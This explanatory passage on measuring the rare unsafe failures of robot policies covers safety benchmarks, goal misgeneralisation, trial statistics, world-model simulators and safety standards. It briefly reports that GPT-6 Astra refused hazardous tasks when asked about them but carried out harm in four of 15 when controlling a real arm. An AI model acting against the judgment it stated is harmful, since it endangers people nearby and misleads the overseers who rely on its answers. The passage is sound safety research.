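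These figures show that a successful episode can be unsafe. They don't show that a policy with more successes is no safer, because failed episodes can be unsafe too. The overall rate combines both:

unsafe share = success rate × unsafe share of successes + failure rate × unsafe share of failures

Fan and colleagues' published rates are enough to calculate each part.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures | Unsafe share overall |
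|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, tabletop | 69.4% | 16% | 39% | 22.6% |
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 97.6% | 17% | 42% | 18.0% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, kitchen | 43.1% | 46% | 49% | 48.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 46% | 67% | 49.9% |

On the tabletop, failures are more than twice as likely as successes to be unsafe, so a policy that fails less often also breaks fewer rules. In the kitchen, the stronger policy completes nearly twice as many tasks, but almost half of its successes are unsafe and its remaining failures are worse, so overall safety hardly changes.

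Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, found a similar split using different rules, which describe how events should follow one another. For example, the robot may release an object only once it is fully inside the cabinet. They divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that policies were not penalised simply for doing more. On tabletop tasks, more successful policies had far fewer violations, with a correlation of −0.99. On kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies, that could easily be chance. Failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times the risk of successful ones, depending on the policy. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) likewise found that weaker models fail more dangerously.

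Policies that complete more tasks are usually safer on simple tasks, but on more complex ones success has been a poor guide to safety. Across Fan and colleagues' benchmarks, among policies tested on the same group of tasks, those with higher success still tended to rank somewhat higher on safety, with a rank correlation of 0.34. All of these comparisons come from simulation. A small test on a real robot arm, which covered only two kinds of rule, found 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes.

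The percentages also depend on the chosen rules. Under a 5 mm limit on moving other objects, almost every bin sweep by Amazon's stowing robot would count as unsafe, because a sweep pushes other goods aside. Yet the 200-newton force limit would allow the 80-newton grip that crushes lightweight boxes. Fan and colleagues switch off a rule when a task requires breaking it, so a warehouse version would need its own exceptions and force limits.

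In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule against some kind of contact. Either the task can't be done without that contact or the rule is too strict, and we can't tell which from the violation count.

Counting violations treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500, so Fan and colleagues also score severity. For contact force, they divide the amount above 200 newtons by 200 and cap the result at 1, so the first contact scores 0.005 and the second scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, and the benchmark averages these scores across episodes. This measure was not designed for catastrophes, and the weighting problem recurs here. Because of the cap, a contact of 4,000 newtons scores the same as one of 400, and one such event in 10,000 episodes raises the average by at most 0.0001.

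Naming a harm makes it possible to train against it. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 episodes from a policy that already succeeded 99.5% of the time. They formed 607 pairs in which both episodes succeeded but only one was safe, so an ordinary success label would be the same for both. After the policy was trained to prefer the safe episode in each pair, the average share of safe episodes across three runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell to 98.7%.

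### Finding harms that nobody has listed

Designers can get criteria for rare harms from records of past accidents. Google's ASIMOV benchmarks do this. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first, which used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to produce 500,000 situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, which used reports from about 100 American emergency departments. One scenario comes from a report of a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth, a hazard that a designer listing dangers for a household robot could easily overlook.

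These benchmarks test whether a model recognises danger, not whether a robot behaves safely. In September 2025, the three leading models identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%.

Newer models do better on at least some of these skills. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a supervising model refuses unsafe commands and asks for help when unsure.

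Accident records have gaps too. They include harm to people more often than harm to goods, because people who are hurt go to hospital. They also can't include accidents that only a new kind of robot would cause. Still, a warehouse with a record of the Robbinsville accident would have good reason to list pressurised irritants as a separate hazard.

### When the specification is right and the robot still fails

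A correct specification doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, because an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, as the one that kept following its partner did. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed another case of this problem, which is called goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent on game levels in which the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

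A warehouse robot could still fail in rare cases even if its reward penalised damage heavily. Suppose every fragile item in training came in bubble wrap. The robot could learn to be gentle with bubble wrap and still crush the first unwrapped jar it handled. Rewriting the penalty wouldn't help, because the penalty was already correct, but varying the packaging in training probably would. A search over different kinds of packaging could find the fault before deployment, but only if it counted damage as a failure.

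Perception can also fail. When a bagged soft toy slid to the floor, Amazon's stowing robot did not sense the fall, even though the company's criterion clearly counted it as a drop.

A model can also break a rule it has been given. Jindal and colleagues gave models explicit limits, such as the maximum weight a robot arm can lift, and asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could handle safely. The models they tested in 2025 chose a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The models had to judge weight or balance from a picture to comply, so much of the difficulty probably lay in perception and physical knowledge.

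Li and colleagues describe a failure by GPT-6 Astra that is harder to blame on perception. The model declined all 15 hazardous tasks when it was shown their opening camera images and asked whether it would carry them out. When it controlled a real arm by setting the joint positions, it refused none of the 15 and completed the harm in four. It evidently recognised the hazards but did not apply that judgment while controlling the arm.

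No study here measures how much each cause contributes to rare robot failures, and the available figures concern more common failures. Fan and colleagues removed about 39% of a policy's unsafe episodes on average, and 63% in the best of three runs, by training it on safety labels. Missing penalties therefore explain a good part of that policy's unsafe behaviour. The rest may come from too little training data, limited perception or tasks that require contact. Faulty criteria accounted for 24% of the failed episodes that Chu and colleagues examined, though those were failures to pass a test, not harms. The published examples of goal misgeneralisation show that it happens, but not how often.

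For routine violations, then, omitted criteria are an important cause, and probably one of the cheapest to fix. For catastrophes the shares are unknown. An operator can still look for the cause of a particular accident by asking these questions in order:

1. Would the written criterion have marked the episode as a failure? If not, the specification has a gap.
2. Did the penalty reflect the harm? If not, training may have accepted the risk in exchange for speed or extra successes.
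3. Did the sensors register what was going wrong? If not, the robot needs better perception, or a rule that keeps it away from such cases.
4. Did the robot behave well whenever some familiar cue was present, such as bubble wrap, and badly without it? If so, it may have learned the wrong goal.

Only the first two faults are in the specification, but the operator has to address them before the others, because an accident that counts as a success under the criterion will never appear on the list of failures to investigate.

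## How can it be shown before deployment that a failure is rare enough?

Before deployment, an operator has only trials as evidence, and usually not many. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports that policies are typically tested in 10 to 60 trials per setting, because a person has to reset the scene each time. That may be enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts will probably not appear.

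### What a few trials can prove

A *confidence interval* gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a set of trials. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard choice when each trial either succeeds or fails. Suppose a robot succeeds in k of n independent trials. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which the probability of k or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

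NVIDIA gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials. The confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%, so the robot might fail anywhere from one attempt in 24 to one in five. With the same success rate in 1,030 trials, the interval runs from 88.0% to 91.8%. About fifteen times as many trials make the interval only about four times narrower, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

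For rare failures, the usual test result is that nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails each attempt independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n attempts without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

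Amazon's stowing robot damaged something in 244 of 100,000 attempts. At that rate, it would have a (1 − 0.00244)⁵⁰, or about 88%, chance of damaging nothing in 50 laboratory trials. By the rule of three, 50 trials without damage would show only that the damage rate was below 6%, a limit about 25 times the actual rate.

| Damage rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Running time at 224 units an hour |
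|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 13 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 18 months |

The times assume one robot running day and night. At the 20 hours a day that Amazon wants, the last row takes 22 months. Whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough depends on how much harm each failure does and how much work the robots do. If robots handled 80% of Amazon's yearly stows, that rate would still mean about 11,000 failures a year, which would be trivial if they were folded book pages but not if they were punctured cans of bear repellent.

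A robot has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true damage rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing the required number of attempts without damaging anything. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The tester can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test that permits some damage. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 4.7 million attempts if one damaged item is permitted, and 6.3 million if two are.

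These numbers are correct only if the tester notices every failure. If inspections catch only one damaged item in ten, the number of attempts needed rises from 3 million to 30 million.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

The method in the earlier example of the nearly full bins is called *importance sampling*. It tests risky conditions more often and gives each of those tests less weight in the estimate. A 34-fold reduction, which Uesato and colleagues achieved for a simulated humanoid, would cut 3 million attempts to about 88,000, or 16 days of running.

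The correction assumes that the tester knows how often each condition occurs. If nearly full bins made up 3% of the work instead of the assumed 1%, the true damage rate would be three times the estimate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* for self-driving cars, where researchers have combined importance sampling with simulation. The real mix of driving conditions is hard to model, so the resulting safety guarantee can be biased.

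### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Ordinary statistical tests require the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who instead checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing is more likely to be misled by chance. If two policies are equally good, the risk of wrongly finding a difference rises from 5% to about 14% when the tester checks five times at equal intervals instead of once at the end.

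A robot that fails too often can still pass a test if the team restarts its count after every failure. Suppose the team wants 3,000 consecutive attempts without a failure, to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A robot that fails at exactly that rate will produce such a run after about 19,000 attempts on average. Restarting is legitimate if the engineers really have fixed the fault, but the report should still include the earlier failures.

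*Sequential tests* let evaluators check results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would, so the overall risk of error stays at the chosen level. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that these tests reduced the number of trials needed to compare policies by 25–35%, and that scores with partial credit could reduce it further. The method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

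Comparing several policies takes more trials, because every pair is another chance to be wrong. Five policies make ten pairs, so a simple correction gives each pair a tenth of the permitted risk of error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a larger share of the risk to pairs that should be easy to tell apart, for example because a simulator showed a large gap. Once a pair is settled, its share passes to the others. The method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous ones. A misleading simulator makes it slower but does not increase the risk of a wrong ranking, provided the tester fixes the initial shares before collecting data. The guarantee also requires each trial to be an independent sample from the same mix of tasks and surroundings.

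Stopping early can't reduce the number of clean attempts the rule of three requires, however. If a test can be passed after fewer than about 3/p clean attempts, a robot with failure rate p will pass it more than 5% of the time. When failures are rare, sequential testing saves time mainly by rejecting bad robots early. If the first damaged item meant failing the test, a robot with Amazon's damage rate would fail after about 410 attempts on average, in less than two hours.

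### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but the simulator may be wrong. SureSim, the method in the 2025 paper by Badithela and colleagues, estimates its error by running some cases both in simulation and on the real robot:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired cases

Suppose a stowing robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated cases, and the warehouse repeats 200 of these with real goods. On those 200, the robot succeeds 84% of the time in reality and 89% in simulation, so the correction is −5 percentage points and the estimated real-world success rate is 85%. This estimate is valid even if the simulator is biased, as long as the paired cases are a random sample of the conditions that matter.

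Pairing only helps if the robot tends to do well in reality on the same cases where it does well in simulation. Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up toy food and other objects, using 60 paired trials per comparison.

| Policy and conditions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy, varied objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
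| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

Adding more simulation soon stopped helping. In the first comparison, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16.0 percentage points, which was already close to the limit set by the 60 real trials. The experiment only approximately met its sampling assumption. The researchers had about 120 real objects, so they drew the extra simulated ones from a different collection and removed types that had no real counterpart.

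This limit is severe for rare failures. Even if the real and simulated outcomes agreed in all 60 pairs, by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to 5% of cases. If the simulated boxes can't be crushed, a million more simulated trials won't reveal the error, and 60 real trials probably won't either.

### Can a learned simulator replace the robot?

A *world model* is a simulator learned from data. It predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements, so engineers don't have to build each scene by hand. A policy can act on the predicted images as if they came from a camera, and a judge then decides from the generated video whether the policy succeeded.

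World models can be good at comparing policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the results of six general-purpose policies, each in the same 90 sessions, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. But the model received the actions each policy had already chosen, so the test didn't show how a policy would react to mistakes in the predicted images.

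A world model can rank policies accurately without predicting failures accurately. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models overestimated success, especially for weak policies, because they showed tasks being completed even after failed grasps. A model with additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a policy that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 80%, but it is nearly 30 times the stowing robot's damage rate.

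Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether these models correctly predict failure. They altered the actions in recordings of successful attempts, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then executed the altered actions to see which failed, and compared the outcomes with the models' predictions.

One released model predicted success (a value above 0.5) for 79% of 484 simulated failures. It gave successful actions almost the same values, so its AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. Another model was trained only on successful demonstrations of a cup task with a real robot arm. For 27 of 30 failing action sequences, it predicted images closer to the successful outcome than to the failed one.

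The model's predictions improved with further training on the executed failures and on altered actions that still succeeded. On the real arm, success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. In simulation, the share of failures that the model predicted would succeed fell to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the main run, the AUROC rose to 0.743, but the share of successful actions that the model predicted would fail also rose, from 31% to 38%.

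A model can produce few false successes by predicting failure almost every time. On a group of longer tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but also predicted failure for 99% of successes, so a developer has to check both kinds of error. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their repair improves the ranking of policies, and their hardware results cover one robot and two objects.

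False successes are especially harmful when the aim is to prove that failures are rare. If a world model simulated success in 80% of the cases where the robot would really fail, a robot that failed once in 1,000 attempts would appear to fail once in 5,000. Running more simulated attempts would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias.

World models also incorrectly predict which conditions cause failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary physics simulator as the reference and looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success. It then ran the same policies in seven world models, which underestimated the change in success in 95.2% of 420 comparisons.

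In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Each condition had only ten runs, so the figures are rough. But repeating the reference runs barely changed the results, so chance alone can't explain errors this large.

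Researchers can still use world models to find conditions worth testing on the real robot, since they can confirm or dismiss a predicted failure with a few trials. A predicted success is much weaker evidence because, as Li and colleagues point out, researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real robot.

### What safety standards require in writing

In addition to relying on trial counts, safety standards require the manufacturer to describe what the machine is for, what could go wrong and why the remaining risk is acceptable. This description records part of the machine's purpose.

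ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the standard that deals most directly with incomplete specifications. It covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 and now lists it as due for revision. The standard doesn't apply to warehouse robots, but its main terms fit them well.

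| Term in ISO 21448 | Meaning | Possible warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | A gap or fault in the specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour in certain conditions | No rule for pressurised cans |
| Triggering condition | The circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour | A can of irritant arrives in a tray |
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to work | Dry, packaged goods from an approved list |
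| Misuse | Use that the manufacturer did not intend | A worker loads an unapproved item to save time |
| Acceptance criterion | The level of risk that counts as reasonable | At most one punctured can per 100,000 hours |
| Validation target | A test result that supports the claim that the system meets the criterion | 300,000 hours without a punctured can |

One of ISO's examples is a cruise control system whose specification doesn't fully define the distance to the car in front, so the car follows too closely. ISO distinguishes this from a performance insufficiency, such as an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car. Completing the specification would fix the first problem, but the second needs better perception.

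The last two rows of the table separate what society will accept from what a test can show. The warehouse example connects the two with the rule of three. ISO's own examples use placeholders such as "one accident per X km". ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts", so the developer still has to choose a number and justify it.

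The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its February 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), an announcement by A3, a trade association that helped write the standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, including risk assessment, stopping functions, and limits on speed and force. It also lists the intended use among the topics for the instruction handbook. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation, from integration to decommissioning.

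Limits on speed and force can work independently of the learned policy, so they offer some protection against faults nobody found in testing. But many consumer and service robots are outside the scope of Part 1, as ISO notes, so a household robot may need to meet other standards. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, also warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

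Robots that have to balance need different rules for stopping. A fixed arm can usually stop safely when the power goes off, but a humanoid may fall on someone. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case can combine several protections, which may greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a filter based on product data lets through at most one pressurised can in 1,000, and the gripper punctures at most one in 1,000 of the cans that reach it. The gripper would then puncture at most one pressurised can in a million.

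By the rule of three, each claim needs 3,000 trials with pressurised cans without a failure, for a total of 6,000 instead of 3 million. The combined claim then has at least 90% confidence, assuming the two protections fail independently. If the filter mainly misses cans with unusual shapes, and the gripper also handles those badly, the real risk could be much higher. The 3,000 gripper trials should therefore include the kinds of can that the filter tends to miss.

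The EU's Machinery Regulation turns some of these ideas into law. It was adopted in 2023 to replace the Machinery Directive and applies from January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. For machines designed to change their own behaviour after sale, they must also consider the foreseeable hazards of those changes. The manufacturer of a warehouse machine would therefore have to consider workers loading liquids to save time, if that behaviour was easy to predict.

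### What if tomorrow's conditions are different?

The main objection to statistical proof is that every calculation above assumes that future conditions will match the test. In a warehouse they often won't, because new products keep arriving. A large number of attempts can also make a test look more varied than it was. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 randomly chosen products 3,000 times each without damage. That is 3 million attempts, but only 1,000 products. By the rule of three, as many as 0.3% of all products could still break every time the robot handles them, which is 3,000 products in a warehouse with a million.

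Changes to the policy cause the same problem. Three million attempts without a failure are evidence about the version that made them, and retraining could introduce a new fault. A company that updates its robots every week would need other evidence that the old results still apply, such as each new version passing a fixed set of difficult cases.

The operator could restrict the robot to the conditions that the test covered, for example by approving only tested types of packaging and having people handle everything else. This makes the statistical claim narrower but more credible. It also requires a reliable way to recognise unapproved items, since an item with the wrong product data could still reach the robot.

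The other answer is to keep collecting evidence after deployment. ISO's standard for road vehicles includes monitoring incidents in the field. A fleet can gather evidence much faster than a laboratory. A hundred robots stowing 224 units an hour for 20 hours a day would handle 448,000 items a day, or about 3 million a week. When failures cause only minor damage, an operator could start with a few robots and add more as the evidence accumulates. Monitoring detects a harm only after it has happened, so if even one occurrence would be unacceptable, the operator needs restrictions or physical safeguards from the start.

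Monitoring also has to target the right items. Suppose 1% of the fleet's items start arriving in new packaging, and the robots damage one in 100 of them. The robots would damage about 45 more items a day, but someone who inspected 1,000 random items a day would take about ten days on average to find the first of these. Inspecting 1,000 items in the new packaging would uncover about ten on the first day.
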